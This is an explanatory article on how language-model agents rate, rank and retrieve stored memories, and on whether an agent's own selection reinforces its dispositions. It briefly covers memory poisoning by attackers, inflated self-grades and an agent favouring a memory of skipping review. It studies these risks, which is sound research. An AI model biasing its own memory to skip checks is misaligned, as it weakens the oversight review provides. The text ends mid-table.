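# How language-model agents score and search their own memories, and whether this reinforces their dispositions

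## How an agent stores and recalls its past

A language-model agent is a computer program that repeatedly calls a large language model to carry out a task. It passes the model's outputs to tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and returns the results to the model. Many agents also keep a written memory outside the model, containing notes on past conversations, logs of attempts, and lessons drawn from them. The agent gives the model only a small part of this memory at a time, and in many designs the model helps to choose that part. It may rate how important each note is, write the search request, or move text between storage that is always included in its input and an archive that it must search. An agent with a settled tendency, such as avoiding a certain tool, could therefore keep retrieving notes that favour that tendency. It is hard to establish whether agents do this, because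 a tendency can also last or grow for other reasons.

An agent needs a memory because its model does not learn from ordinary use. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and later conversations do not change them. Beyond its weights, the model has only its *context*, the text it is given when it produces its next output. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the need for memory to three limits: contexts of fixed size, weights that do not change, and weak ways to carry information between interactions. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on a large codebase for a week. Without memory, it has to rediscover the directory layout every Monday and may retry the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

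A longer context is a limited substitute for a managed memory. It does not carry over from one session to the next, it takes more computation to process, and models recall material from the middle of a long text less reliably than material at either end. Du cites results from MemoryArena, a benchmark in which later sessions depend on what the agent learned in earlier ones. The completion rate fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when a long-context model replaced an agent that actively managed a memory. A memory also differs from a search engine over documents because, as Han and colleagues point out, it requires decisions about what to keep, when to revise it and what to delete. These decisions matter more because the stored text is largely a record of the agent's own actions.

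### From event to action

Many later systems follow the design in *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), which filled a simulated town with twenty-five characters and used a language model to produce the behaviour of each. Suppose Isabella Rodriguez, a character who works in a café, sees another character, Maria Lopez, studying for a chemistry test over a coffee. The program writes a sentence describing this into Isabella's *memory store*, the text kept outside the model and carried over to later steps or sessions. The sentence and its metadata make up one *entry*. Here the metadata include the time of creation, the time of last access and an importance score, a number the model assigns when the program creates the entry.

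The entry then sits in the store with hundreds of others until something calls for it. That something is a *query*, a piece of text that stands for what the agent needs to know now. To compare the query with the entries, the program turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts on similar subjects get lists pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two such lists $u$ and $v$:

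$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain many numbers, and individual numbers don't need to mean anything on their own. This toy example uses just three, which stand for study, social life and café supplies, and Isabella's store holds three entries. The first column of scores is for the query "How are Maria's studies going?", with embedding (1, 0, 0), and the second is for "Would Maria help with the party?", with embedding (0, 1, 0).

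| Entry | Embedding | Score for the studies query | Score for the party query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria is studying for a chemistry test over coffee | (4, 3, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Isabella and Maria talked about planning a Valentine's party | (5, 12, 0) | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| The refrigerator is empty | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

*Ranking* puts the entries in order of score, and *retrieval* places the top ones in the context. If there is room for a single entry, the studies query brings back the chemistry test and the party query brings back the conversation. The store is the same in both cases, and so is the formula; the wording of the query alone settles which piece of the past the model gets to see. (Park and colleagues add recency and importance to the score, so that similarity is only one part of it.)

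The model now produces an action from a context that includes the retrieved entry. In the simulation, Isabella asked Maria to help decorate the café, and Maria agreed. The program records what a character does as well as what it sees, so a request like this also becomes an entry that later queries can retrieve.

### The loop in two equations

Du writes this cycle as a pair of equations, one for acting and one for remembering:

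$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\; \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\; g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$, which may be a message from a user or the output of a tool. The function $\mathcal{R}$ reads from the memory store $M_t$ and returns the entries that go into the context. The policy $\pi_\theta$, in practice the language model with weights $\theta$, combines the input, the retrieved entries and the current goals $g_t$ into an action $a_t$. The function $\mathcal{U}$ then updates the store using the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ from the environment and any reward-like signal $r_t$, such as a grade for the attempt.

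The weights $\theta$ carry no time index. All change over time in the agent's way of responding therefore has to pass through $M$. Putting the second equation into the first, one step later, makes the feedback visible:

$$a_{t+1} = \pi_\theta\big(x_{t+1},\; \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t),\, x_{t+1}),\; g_{t+1}\big)$$

The expression for the later action now includes the earlier action $a_t$. The earlier action can influence the later one only if $\mathcal{U}$ keeps some trace of it and $\mathcal{R}$ selects that trace. Du stresses that, besides appending text, a well-designed system uses $\mathcal{U}$ to summarise, merge duplicates, score priority, resolve contradictions and sometimes delete. In the same survey, Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

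*From Storage to Experience* (2026) defines the whole store separately from the portion retrieved at a given step. This distinction is useful because an audit of the store alone could find plenty of evidence on both sides of a question and miss that every retrieval from it is one-sided.

### Where the model's own judgement enters

In Du's notation, only the policy has the subscript $\theta$. In many agents, though, the same model also does part of the reading and writing, so these could fairly be written $\mathcal{R}_\theta$ and $\mathcal{U}_\theta$. The model's judgement can enter at four places.

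The model's judgment can first enter when the agent writes a memory. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) describes memory formation as selective, with the system extracting what looks useful for the future and dropping much of the rest. If the model does the extracting, its view of what happened and what is worth noting shapes the record before any search takes place. The survey also lists systems in which the model judges which old entries to prune.

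Besides the importance score, some agents store a *self-grade*, the agent's own judgement of whether a past answer or action was correct or useful. On a benchmark, a program can check answers against a key, but Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) note in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* that in deployment there is usually no key when the agent writes to its store. The agent uses its own judgement instead, or that of a closely related model. Once the self-grade affects which entries the agent retrieves or how much it trusts them, it works much like a reward, although no training takes place.

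A third place is the query. The raw input often makes a poor one. Du observes that a user who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, but the stored sentence most similar to the question may be something else. Designers therefore often let the model compose a *self-written query*. To write a good one, the model has to guess what the useful entry will look like, and that guess can lean towards what the model already takes to be true. Some agents also choose whether to search at all. Hu and colleagues warn that an agent that overestimates its own knowledge skips the search, and nothing signals the omission.

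The last choice is the *memory tier*, the level of storage that holds an entry. Text in an always-visible tier influences every step without a query, while archived text has no influence until a search finds it. An agent that can move entries between the two can keep a note in its context permanently, or move it to the archive and possibly never read it again.

Fixed rules can do all four jobs instead of the model, for instance by saving every turn, ranking records by similarity to the raw input and expiring them after a set number of days. Du distinguishes such hard-coded control from designs that prompt the model to perform the operations and designs that train it to do so. An experimenter can therefore let the model's judgement affect one job while fixed rules handle the others.

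### The question and its three conditions

A *disposition* here is a stable tendency in what an agent believes, prefers or does, described by its behaviour. Words such as "believes" do not imply an inner life; Park and colleagues give a similar caution about describing their characters as acting and going places. *Reinforcement* means that retrieved text strengthens a disposition without changing the model's weights, whereas reinforcement learning usually does change them.

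Du offers a case that shows the worry well. An agent concludes, wrongly, that a certain programming interface always returns errors when it uses a particular setting. It stores that conclusion, avoids the interface from then on, and so never collects the evidence that would overturn it. Du calls this self-reinforcing error and likens it to confirmation bias. The story is plausible, but it runs several claims together, and each of them could fail separately. For an agent's selection of its own memories to reinforce a disposition, three things have to hold:

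1. The disposition changes what the agent retrieves.
2. What the agent retrieves pushes its behaviour towards the disposition.
3. Repetition of the cycle strengthens the disposition more than an independent selector would.

A *selector* is whatever determines which entries are retrieved, whether a formula, the agent itself or another model. To test whether an agent's disposition changes retrieval, an experimenter can give two agents the same store and task, vary only the disposition, and compare the entries retrieved. To test whether retrieved text reinforces the disposition in the agent's behaviour, the experimenter needs to keep the model and task fixed and vary the text. It could well have no such effect. Agents sometimes ignore what they retrieve, as Du notes, and an agent that avoids an interface might retrieve a detailed record of an old failure, see that the fault lay in its own code,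 and try again.

The comparison with an independent selector takes more explaining. Imagine that the agent avoids the interface in 40% of suitable tasks at the start and in 70% after fifty rounds (invented figures). The rise looks like reinforcement by self-selection, but the interface may really be unreliable, in which case any honest memory would teach the agent to avoid it. The store may also contain mostly failures, so that even a random draw would return them. And a model that sees its own earlier choices may simply copy them, whoever picked the ones it sees. To separate these causes one needs a second copy of the agent with the same weights, starting store, tasks and number of retrieved entries, and with a selector that does not share the disposition. Write $D(T)$ for the strength of the disposition after $T$ rounds. The condition is then

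$$D_{\text{own}}(T) - D_{\text{own}}(0) \;>\; D_{\text{ind}}(T) - D_{\text{ind}}(0),$$

with the left-hand side above zero, since a disposition that merely fades more slowly has not grown stronger. If the second copy ends at 65%, self-selection accounts for five of the thirty points and ordinary memory for the other twenty-five.

A different model is not necessarily an independent selector. In the memory stores that Asadolahi and colleagues examined, more capable graders tracked the truth better, but their errors still correlated with the bias in the agent's own grades. The comparison selector should not overrate the same entries as the agent, and a more capable model with the same biases will still do so. Ranking by similarity alone is the obvious candidate, but the agent's judgement can still influence the selection if the agent writes the query. Asadolahi and colleagues also point out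 that when the stored grade appears next to an entry, an inflated grade can raise the agent's trust in a wrong memory even if the grade played no part in selecting it.

Reinforcement under the three conditions is not necessarily harmful. The same cycle could strengthen a useful habit, such as running tests before submitting code, and Asadolahi and colleagues accept that self-graded memory can help where what looks right to the agent usually is right.

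### Persistence and planted memories

A disposition can also persist in a memory store without getting stronger. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes two ways an error can persist. In the simpler one, the agent stores a faulty rule and keeps retrieving it. In the other, called error reproduction, the faulty rule shapes the agent's actions, a record of those actions enters the store, and the agent later derives a new rule from that record that repeats the old mistake. Deleting the original rule then does not remove the rules derived from its effects. Wang and colleagues report associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account, but they note that amplification need not follow. An error that recurs at the same strength in every round persists, but it has not been reinforced in the sense used here, because $D(T)$ stays flat.

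Memory poisoning, in which an attacker slips misleading text into the store, differs from the loop that Asadolahi and colleagues study, in which the agent itself writes the mistaken entry and the inflated grade. A planted entry may be retrieved often and change behaviour a great deal, but it comes from outside the agent. Both problems can occur in one system. An attacker's false note about the interface might give the agent its first reason to avoid it, and the agent's own queries might then keep retrieving the note. Only this later stage would be evidence of self-reinforcement, and only if an agent with an independent selector, given the same planted note, came to avoid the interface less.

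## Importance scores: how a model's rating enters the ranking

The importance score is the easiest place to examine how a model's judgement affects what an agent recalls, because it enters the ranking as one number in a short formula. Park and colleagues introduced this formula, which makes it possible to calculate exactly how much changing a rating alters what the model sees.

### The rule in *Generative Agents*

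When the program creates an entry, it asks the language model to rate the entry's "poignancy" from 1 to 10. The prompt gives brushing teeth and making a bed as examples of purely mundane events, and a break-up and a college acceptance as examples of extremely poignant ones. The model rated tidying a room a 2 and inviting a crush on a date an 8. The model never revises a rating, even if later events show that the entry was trivial or crucial.

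The prompt printed in Park and colleagues' paper contains the text of the memory but no description of the character. A shy character and an outgoing one should therefore get the same rating for the same sentence, apart from random variation in the model's output. The rating reflects what the model generally rates as poignant, and a character's disposition can influence it only through the wording of the memory.

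Importance is one of three components of the ranking score, along with recency and relevance. Recency depends on when the program last retrieved the entry, which may be long after it wrote the entry. If that was $h$ hours ago in the simulated world, recency is $0.995^h$, which halves about every 138 hours. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the entry and the query.

The components have different ranges, so the program first brings each of them onto a scale from 0 to 1 by *min-max scaling*. If $x_i$ is the value of a component for entry $i$, the scaled value is

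$$\tilde{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \min_j x_j}{\max_j x_j - \min_j x_j}$$

where $j$ runs over all the entries in the ranking. The lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The score of an entry is then a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}_i = \alpha_{\text{recency}}\,\tilde{r}_i + \alpha_{\text{importance}}\,\tilde{p}_i + \alpha_{\text{relevance}}\,\tilde{s}_i$$

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1, and the program places as many of the top-ranked entries in the context as will fit. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026), a comparison of memory systems on scientific papers, reports that the released code also uses weights of 1. This account is second-hand, and some adaptations of the rule use very different weights, so anyone who reuses the numbers should check the code.

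### Ranking three memories

A hypothetical agent does office work and has room in its context for one memory entry. It faces a new task with a tight deadline, and its store holds the three entries below.

| Entry | Hours since last retrieval | Similarity to query | Rating | Scaled recency | Scaled relevance | Scaled importance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: met the deadline by skipping review | 48 | 0.62 | 8 | 0 | 0.89 | 1 | 1.89 |
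| B: review found my error | 24 | 0.66 | 4 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.81 |
| C: tidied a folder | 1 | 0.30 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The raw recency values for A, B and C are 0.786, 0.887 and 0.995. B is 0.101 above the lowest value and the range is 0.209, so B's scaled recency is 0.101 / 0.209, or 0.48.

A comes first, so the model reads about a deadline met by skipping review. A ranks above B only because of its rating, since B is more recent and more similar to the query. If the model had instead rated the three entries 4, 8 and 2, the totals would have been 1.22, 2.48 and 1.00, and the model would have read about the error that the review caught. Even raising B's original rating from 4 to 5 would have brought its total to 1.98 and put it ahead of A.

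An agent with a disposition to skip review would meet the first of the three conditions here if that disposition led it to rate A above B. Experiments would have to show whether any model's ratings are biased in this way. The calculation shows only how large the bias would have to be to change the ranking, and one point is enough when the scores are close.

### Retrieval makes an entry recent again

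Retrieving A updates its last-retrieval time. One hour later, with the original ratings and the same query, A was last retrieved 1 hour ago, B 25 hours ago and C 2 hours ago. The totals are now 2.89, 1.33 and 0.96. A's lead over B has grown from 0.07 to 1.56 only because of recency. A has gained a full point of scaled recency, and B has lost its 0.48 because it has now gone longest without retrieval.

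At this stage, A would be retrieved even without its high rating. With A rated 4 and B rated 8, A would score 2.22 and B 2.00. An hour earlier, the same ratings put B ahead by 1.26.

This feedback doesn't require any bias in the ratings, since an entry the program picked at random would gain the same advantage. In the comparison with an independent selector, both copies of the agent therefore need the same recency rule. Otherwise an experimenter could attribute an advantage that came from recency to the agent's ratings.

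*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this kind of refresh to a computer cache, which keeps recently used data. Memories that the agent uses often stay "fresh" however old they are. The guide also recommends decay over time, partly because users' preferences change and a preference from six months ago may be out of date. But if the agent keeps retrieving an outdated preference, each retrieval renews it, and the decay never takes effect.

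### What the scaling does when the store changes

Under min-max scaling, an entry's score depends on what else is in the store. Suppose the original three entries are joined by D, "the office flooded", with a rating of 10, a similarity of 0.30 and 48 hours since its last retrieval. The ratings now run from 2 to 10, so A's scaled importance drops from 1 to 0.75 and B's from 0.33 to 0.25. A scores 1.64, B scores 1.73 and D scores 1.00. B therefore moves ahead of A, even though D is irrelevant to the task and does not reach the context. If the flood had happened an hour ago, D would have scored 2.00 and taken the only place in the context, despite tying with C as the least relevant entry.

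Old entries have a comparable effect on recency. Suppose the fourth entry is instead another note about a folder, with a rating of 2, a similarity of 0.30 and thirty days since its last retrieval. Raw recency now ranges from 0.03 to 0.995, and B's advantage over A on this component shrinks from 0.48 to 0.10. The totals are 2.67 for A and 2.22 for B. Retrieving A would now add about 0.22 points to its recency instead of a full point. Retrieving the old note would add the most, taking its recency from 0 to 1. So in a store with a long history, the refresh matters most for old entries that a query happens to bring back.

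When a memory store covers only a short period, scaling magnifies small differences in age. Park and colleagues' simulation of the whole town lasted two days of game time. Over those 48 hours, raw recency falls only from 1 to 0.79, but scaling stretches that decline across the full range from 0 to 1.

Idle time has no effect. If every entry ages by another $h$ hours, every raw recency value shrinks by the same factor, $0.995^h$, which cancels in the fraction. A's lead one hour after its retrieval is therefore the same a week later, unless the agent has written or retrieved something in the meantime, which can reduce the lead.

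Scaling also removes uniform differences between raters. Ratings of 9, 5 and 3 produce the same scaled values as 8, 4 and 2, or 5, 3 and 2. A model that rates everything generously, or uses only the lower half of the scale, may therefore leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking changes only if the model favours some entries over others, so general inflation is much less of a concern than inflation confined to the entries that fit a disposition.

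### How later systems changed the rule

Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Life Project*, built animated characters that talk to each other over a series of sessions, or episodes. They replaced the sum with a product and added a forgetting curve. For a memory $m$ they compute

$$r_m = a + (1-a)\,e^{-k\,\Delta T/(2 N_m p_m)}$$

where $\Delta T$ is the number of episodes since the character last recalled the memory, $N_m$ is the number of times it has accessed the memory, $p_m$ is the poignancy on a scale from 1 to 9, and $a$ and $k$ are constants. Cai and colleagues call $r_m$ the forgetting rate, though a high value means a well-preserved memory. The final score is $r_m$ multiplied by the cosine similarity, and a memory whose $r_m$ falls below a threshold drops out of retrieval.

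Access count and poignancy appear in the formula only as a product, so a second access has the same effect as doubling a memory's rating. For example, suppose $a = 0$ and $k = 1$ (invented values) and ten episodes pass. A memory with a rating of 4 has $r_m = 0.29$ after one access, 0.54 after two and 0.73 after four. A memory with a rating of 8 and one access also has 0.54. Every past retrieval continues to slow the decay, whereas the original rule counts only the latest one, so an early run of retrievals can protect a memory for a long time. The effect of importance is still limited, because similarity is multiplied by $r_m$, which cannot exceed 1. A memory with a similarity of 0.30 therefore can't score more than 0.30, which makes a dramatic but irrelevant event less likely to crowd out a relevant one.

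After each episode, the model summarises the main events and rates the poignancy of each. Its prompt includes the character's personality, emotions, motivations and central beliefs, along with general statements about how people with such traits behave, for example that a highly curious person tends to seek explanations. In one example, a character called Young Jack asks about a bookshelf and shows curiosity about the memories it holds, and the model rates this event 7. The character's disposition is therefore in the context when the model writes the entry and gives it the rating that sets how slowly it will fade.

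Memories can also influence a character's disposition. The characters in *Digital Life Project* use retrieved events and thoughts to update their motivations, beliefs and relationships, which then go into the next prompt for summarising events. A character's disposition can therefore affect its ratings, which affect the memories it retrieves, which in turn change its disposition. However, the design shows only that this loop is possible. The ratings might depend so heavily on the events themselves that the character's traits hardly matter.

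*GATSim* (Liu, Li and Ma, 2025), a simulation of travel in a city, still adds importance to an entry's score, alongside recency and a match on keywords, meaning, or place and time. It also uses the rating to set the entry's expiry date through a power function, so an entry with a low rating can be removed before any query retrieves it. A single judgement made when the entry is written therefore has longer-lasting effects for more significant entries.

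A high rating does not make an entry true. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that reflected, on the first day of the simulation, that traffic on a certain avenue had been consistently congested during the morning commute, though it had never travelled there. If such a reflection received a high rating, it would outlast accurate notes on uneventful journeys. (Self-grades of correctness are a separate judgement.)

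*GATSim* also divides the work between models, using the largest to plan the agents' days and a smaller, cheaper one to score importance. Both belong to the Qwen family, so the model that rates memories may not be independent of the one that plans.

Designers also disagree about how much the rating should count. *AURA* (2026), a prototype for agents that try to detect needs a user has not stated, gives importance a weight of 0.4, and recency and relevance 0.3 each. If a model is available, AURA asks it for a rating from 1 to 10; otherwise it uses a keyword rule based on emotional salience. LangChain's *GenerativeAgentMemory*, a component of a widely used programming library, has a default importance weight of 0.15. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapts the rule for coding agents, with weights of 0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance. The next table applies these weights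 to the scaled values from the original worked example and ignores the systems' differences in decay and scaling.

| Weights for recency, relevance and importance | Total for A | Total for B | Entry returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (Park and colleagues) | 1.89 | 1.81 | A |
| 0.5, 3, 2 (*Measure Before You Manage*) | 4.67 | 3.91 | A |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 (*AURA*) | 0.67 | 0.58 | A |
| 1, 1, 0.15 (importance weight from LangChain) | 1.04 | 1.53 | B |
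| 1, 1, 0 (importance removed) | 0.89 | 1.48 | B |

With the recency and relevance weights at 1, A ranks first only if the importance weight exceeds about 0.89. The designer's choice of weight can therefore determine whether a bias in the model's ratings changes the result of this query.

*AURA* also drops min-max scaling and divides the rating by 10, so a new entry cannot reverse the order of two existing ones the way the flood did. The rating still affects the total heavily. A four-point difference in rating changes the total by 0.16, as much as a difference of 0.53 in similarity.

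Systems also differ in how they score recency. *Towards the "Digital Me"* (2025), a design for conversational agents that stand in for a particular person, combines the time since creation with the time since last access, so retrieving an old entry does not make it count as entirely new. Its decay rates and the weights of the two parts came from trial and error. *AgentIR* (2026) adds a recency bonus, small enough to act as a tie-breaker, to the combined results of a keyword search and an embedding search. The bonus depends on the record's age, so retrieval does not renew it. Each record also has an importance weight between 0 and 1, which adds to the score separately.

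The definition of an access can matter as much as the formula. In the earlier experiments of *Measure Before You Manage*, the software updated an item's clock whenever it automatically included the item in the prompt, even if the agent hadn't requested it. As a result, a policy meant to keep the most recently used items could end up ordering them by creation date. For the adapted retrieval rule, the researchers added a separate clock that resets only when the rule selects an item. This tracks use more closely, but a selection still counts as an access even if the agent doesn't use the item.

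Importance scores assigned by a model are still in use. Sheverev and colleagues judge that most retrieval-based memories still follow the scheme from *Generative Agents*, though they give no count. They report that Mem0, one of the most popular memory frameworks, ranks by relevance, importance and recency. Mem0's *Memory decay for long running agents* describes an option that slightly boosts recently accessed memories and dampens idle ones without deleting any. Mesa-LLM, a library for simulated agents, includes a memory module (*Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*) that combines a model's importance rating with the 0.995 decay. The module measures recency by an entry's age in steps and, according to its documentation, cannot yet score relevance with embeddings.

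Other designs do not use such a rating. The simulated travellers in *Modeling realistic human behavior using generative agents in a multimodal transport system* (2025), which is set in Toulouse, rank memories by context, season and time decay. In *EvolveMem* (2026), a model diagnoses how retrieval is performing and can then change the weights of different search methods, the number of results and the half-life of the time decay. It cannot set an importance weight. A bias in this model would affect the retrieval rule for the whole store rather than individual entries, so an audit of per-entry ratings would miss it.

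### What the evaluations tested

The original study offers less evidence about importance scores than its influence might suggest. Park and colleagues interviewed the characters at the end of the simulation and asked 100 participants to rank the answers by believability. Each participant compared answers from the full system, three reduced versions of it, and human crowdworkers writing in character. The first reduced version had no access to reflections (higher-level conclusions that the agent draws from its memories). The second also lost its plans, and the third also lost its observations, leaving it with no memories.

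The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a scoring method from multiplayer games. A higher rating means that a version tends to win its comparisons. The full system scored 29.89. The score fell to 26.88 without reflections, 25.64 without reflections and plans, and 21.21 without any memories. The crowdworkers scored 22.95. These results support the value of memories and of the different kinds of memory. They don't show that the importance rating helps, because no version kept the memories and only removed the rating or replaced it with a random number.

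The interviews also could not show whether the effects of selection accumulate. Park and colleagues took the memories for all versions from a two-day simulation run with the full system, so that the versions would be comparable. They point out that reduced systems would have experienced different events if they had run from the start. A bias in the ratings could have built up over the two days and affected every version with access to the memories.

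Some characters failed to retrieve memories they needed. Tom, for instance, recalled that he planned to discuss the mayoral election with Isabella at her Valentine's Day party, but he didn't retrieve the conversation in which he had heard about the party. As a result, he was unsure whether there would be one. A low importance rating for that conversation could cause this failure, but so could low similarity to the question or a long time since the conversation was last retrieved.

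More recently, *Measure Before You Manage* tested an adapted version of the rule on a coding agent that worked on software issues with a limit on how much text it could keep in its context. The program had the model rate each item from 1 to 10 for its future relevance to the work. Predicting usefulness, rather than rating emotional poignancy as in the original prompt, arguably leaves more room for a model's views about which methods work. The researchers compared the adapted rule with four other ways of managing the context, and ran eight of the 24 tasks under every condition.

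The main outcome was the number of tool calls that repeated an earlier one exactly. The adapted rule averaged 0.75 of these per task, compared with 1.125 for a simple policy that favoured the newest items. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.25 fewer calls to 0.375 more, and none of the four comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The ratings required 285 extra model calls over the eight tasks. Runs under the adapted rule took 67 seconds longer on average than runs under the newest-first policy, although some of that difference may be because the agent acted differently.

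The study ran only a few tasks, once each, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Repeated calls are also a weak measure of success, because rerunning a test after an edit is often sensible, and the researchers had no valid check on whether the agent had fixed the issues. They describe the comparison as "not a score ablation". Even the newest-first policy, which packed items into the context the same way, differed from the adapted rule in its use of importance and relevance and in its definition of recency. Comparing the adapted rule with a version whose importance weight was zero would have isolated the effect of the rating.

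Neither evaluation measured how closely ratings agree between models, prompts or personas. In the coding study, the program stored each rating for the rest of the run, so the model did not rate the same item twice. Consistent ratings within a run are therefore not evidence that the model would give the same number if asked again.

A study of how well ratings agree should report changes in retrieval as well as the correlation. Two models could agree closely over hundreds of entries and still differ by one point on B, which is enough to change what the agent reads before its deadline. One model could also rate everything two points higher than another without changing which entries the program retrieves. To find how much a disposition contributes to the ratings, an experimenter could take the prompt that Cai and colleagues used, keep the text of the events fixed, and have the same model rate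 them with and without the character's beliefs in the prompt. Repeating the ratings under each prompt would show how much of the difference was random variation, and ranking the entries with both sets of ratings would show whether the rest was large enough to change what the agent retrieved.

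## Self-written queries and memory tiers: how the agent decides what to look for

An importance rating affects what a model reads only when a search ranks the rated entry. In *Generative Agents*, the program starts that search whenever a character has to act and uses the character's current situation as the query. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the model decide when to search, what to search for and which notes stay in its context window, so the model's judgement can affect retrieval even if no entry has a rating.

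### The tiers of MemGPT

An operating system can let a program use more memory than the computer has by moving data between fast memory and the disk. MemGPT applies this idea to a language model, with the context as the fast memory and two databases as the disk.

The context begins with instructions that the model cannot edit. They describe the tiers and list the functions, such as search and edit, that the model can call by writing a command in its output. The *working context* follows and is a fixed-size block for key facts about the user and the agent's persona. The model can rewrite this block only through function calls. The rest is a queue of recent messages, system warnings and function results, which begins with a summary of older messages that the program has removed.

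Of the two databases, recall storage holds every message, which a component called the queue manager saves automatically. Archival storage holds texts of any length, including notes the model chooses to save and documents someone uploads.

The queue manager also tracks how full the context is. At a set level, such as 70% of the limit, it inserts a warning so that the model can save what it needs. At 100%, it removes a batch of messages, such as half the context's worth, and generates a new summary from the previous summary and the removed messages. The originals stay in recall storage indefinitely, but they return to the context only if the model searches for them.

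Search results arrive one page at a time so that they don't overflow the context. After a function call, the program runs the model again immediately only if the model has set a special flag. Otherwise it waits for the next event, such as a user message or a timer. The model therefore has to decide each time to read another page or try another query.

### One fact's route to the archive and back

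Suppose a MemGPT agent helps a company move its billing records to a new system. Afterwards the user writes: "Forty invoices went missing because the old system puts the day before the month. We restored them from the backup." Six weeks later, the user asks the agent to plan the same move for the payroll records.

| Stage | What the program does | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | Adds it to the queue and saves a copy in recall storage | Whether to note the fact in the working context at once |
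| The context is 70% full | Inserts a warning | Whether to save the fact, in which tier and in what words |
| The context is full | Removes the message and updates the summary | What the summary keeps, if the same model writes it |
| The payroll request arrives | Adds it to the queue | Whether to search, and in which database |
| The agent searches | Finds matching texts and returns the first page | How to word the query, and whether to read more pages |
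| The fact comes back | Adds the result to the context | Whether to use the fact, and whether to keep it in the working context this time |

If the model puts the fact in the working context and leaves it there, it won't need to search for the fact when the payroll request arrives. If the model saves nothing, a good search could still find the original message in recall storage.

The wording of the saved note matters too. The model might archive the sentence "Forty invoices went missing, and the backup restored them." This is true but omits the detail the payroll plan needs, the date format. The agent could find the note in a later search and still not know what to check.

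Packer and colleagues found that their agent often gave up on a search early. In one test, it answered 50 questions using a database of Wikipedia passages. The passage with the answer often ranked below the first dozen results, and the agent often stopped before it had gone through all the pages of results. Another test required chains of lookups, in which the value stored under one key could be the key to another value. With GPT-4, the agent completed chains of every length tested, but with GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-3.5 it began to fail at two levels of nesting because it made too few lookups. These models are now old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. But the differences between the models show that two agents with the same store and search function can stop looking at different points.

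### Letta and other recent designs

The company behind MemGPT originally shared the system's name and is now called Letta, according to its *Agent Architecture Naming History*. Its earlier products kept the division between visible and searchable text. Memory blocks stay in the context, while Letta's *Archival memory* describes a database whose entries an agent cannot pin to the context or easily change or delete. The agent can tag entries when it saves them and later limit a search to certain tags. If it tagged the invoice note "billing", a search limited to "payroll" would miss it.

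Letta has since announced that ordinary file operations will replace its special memory functions. Letta's *MemFS* describes a memory store kept as a folder of text files under git, a version-control system that records each saved change. Files at the top level of the folder enter the context on every turn. Subfolders with their own index stay out until the agent opens them, but a top-level index lists them so that their names can guide the agent. The agent can therefore change a note's tier by moving its file. By default, the agent finds notes with ordinary file-search and reading tools rather than embedding search, but developers can install an add-on for keyword and semantic search.

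In an earlier version of this design, Letta kept the whole file tree in the context and gave each file a short description. The agent could change its notes, and it could also reorganise the folders and rewrite the descriptions that would guide its later searches.

Letta's *Memory & dreaming* describes background agents that review recent conversations and update the memory store after a set number of steps or when the program compresses the context. The main agent can review the proposed changes in a second background conversation, without asking the user for approval. A separate command checks where notes are stored and whether any are duplicates. If a background agent runs on the same model as the main agent, it may share that agent's disposition.

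Letta's newer architecture also drops the flag for continuing after a function call, because developers now train models to carry out several steps in a row and decide when to stop. How long an agent keeps searching therefore depends more on the model's training than it did in MemGPT.

*Context Cartography* (Wu and Gartner, 2026) compares Letta with three systems that divide the choice differently. OpenViking can load a stored item as a summary of about 100 tokens (word fragments), as a longer version of about 1,000, or in full. It also records the path it followed through its folders, which would help an auditor. MemOS tries to predict which memories the agent will need and loads them before the agent asks. Claude Code, a coding agent, sends subagents to explore and gives the main agent only their condensed findings, so the main agent never sees most of what they read.

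Developers can also use reinforcement learning to teach a model to manage its memory. Du describes AgeMem, which trains a model to store, retrieve, update, summarise and discard entries. The model learned to summarise intermediate results before its context filled up, and to discard entries that added nothing new. Du warns that learned forgetting could delete information that matters for safety, and that it is hard to explain why the model chose a particular memory operation. Rewards for finishing tasks should discourage searches that miss something essential, but they would do less to discourage one-sided searches that still let the model finish the task.

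### How the wording of a query changes the result

To plan the payroll move, the agent might look up how the billing move went. Suppose its archive contains the four entries below, all of them true. Each invented embedding has three numbers, which stand for the billing project, success and trouble. The three queries, with their embeddings, are "What worked in the billing move?" (4, 3, 0), "What went wrong in the billing move?" (4, 0, 3) and "What happened in the billing move?" (1, 0, 0).

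| Entry | Embedding | What worked? | What went wrong? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: moving everything in one night kept the disruption short | (3, 4, 0) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| B: moving everything in one night left no time to check the totals | (3, 0, 4) | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| C: the billing records moved on the night of 3 March | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
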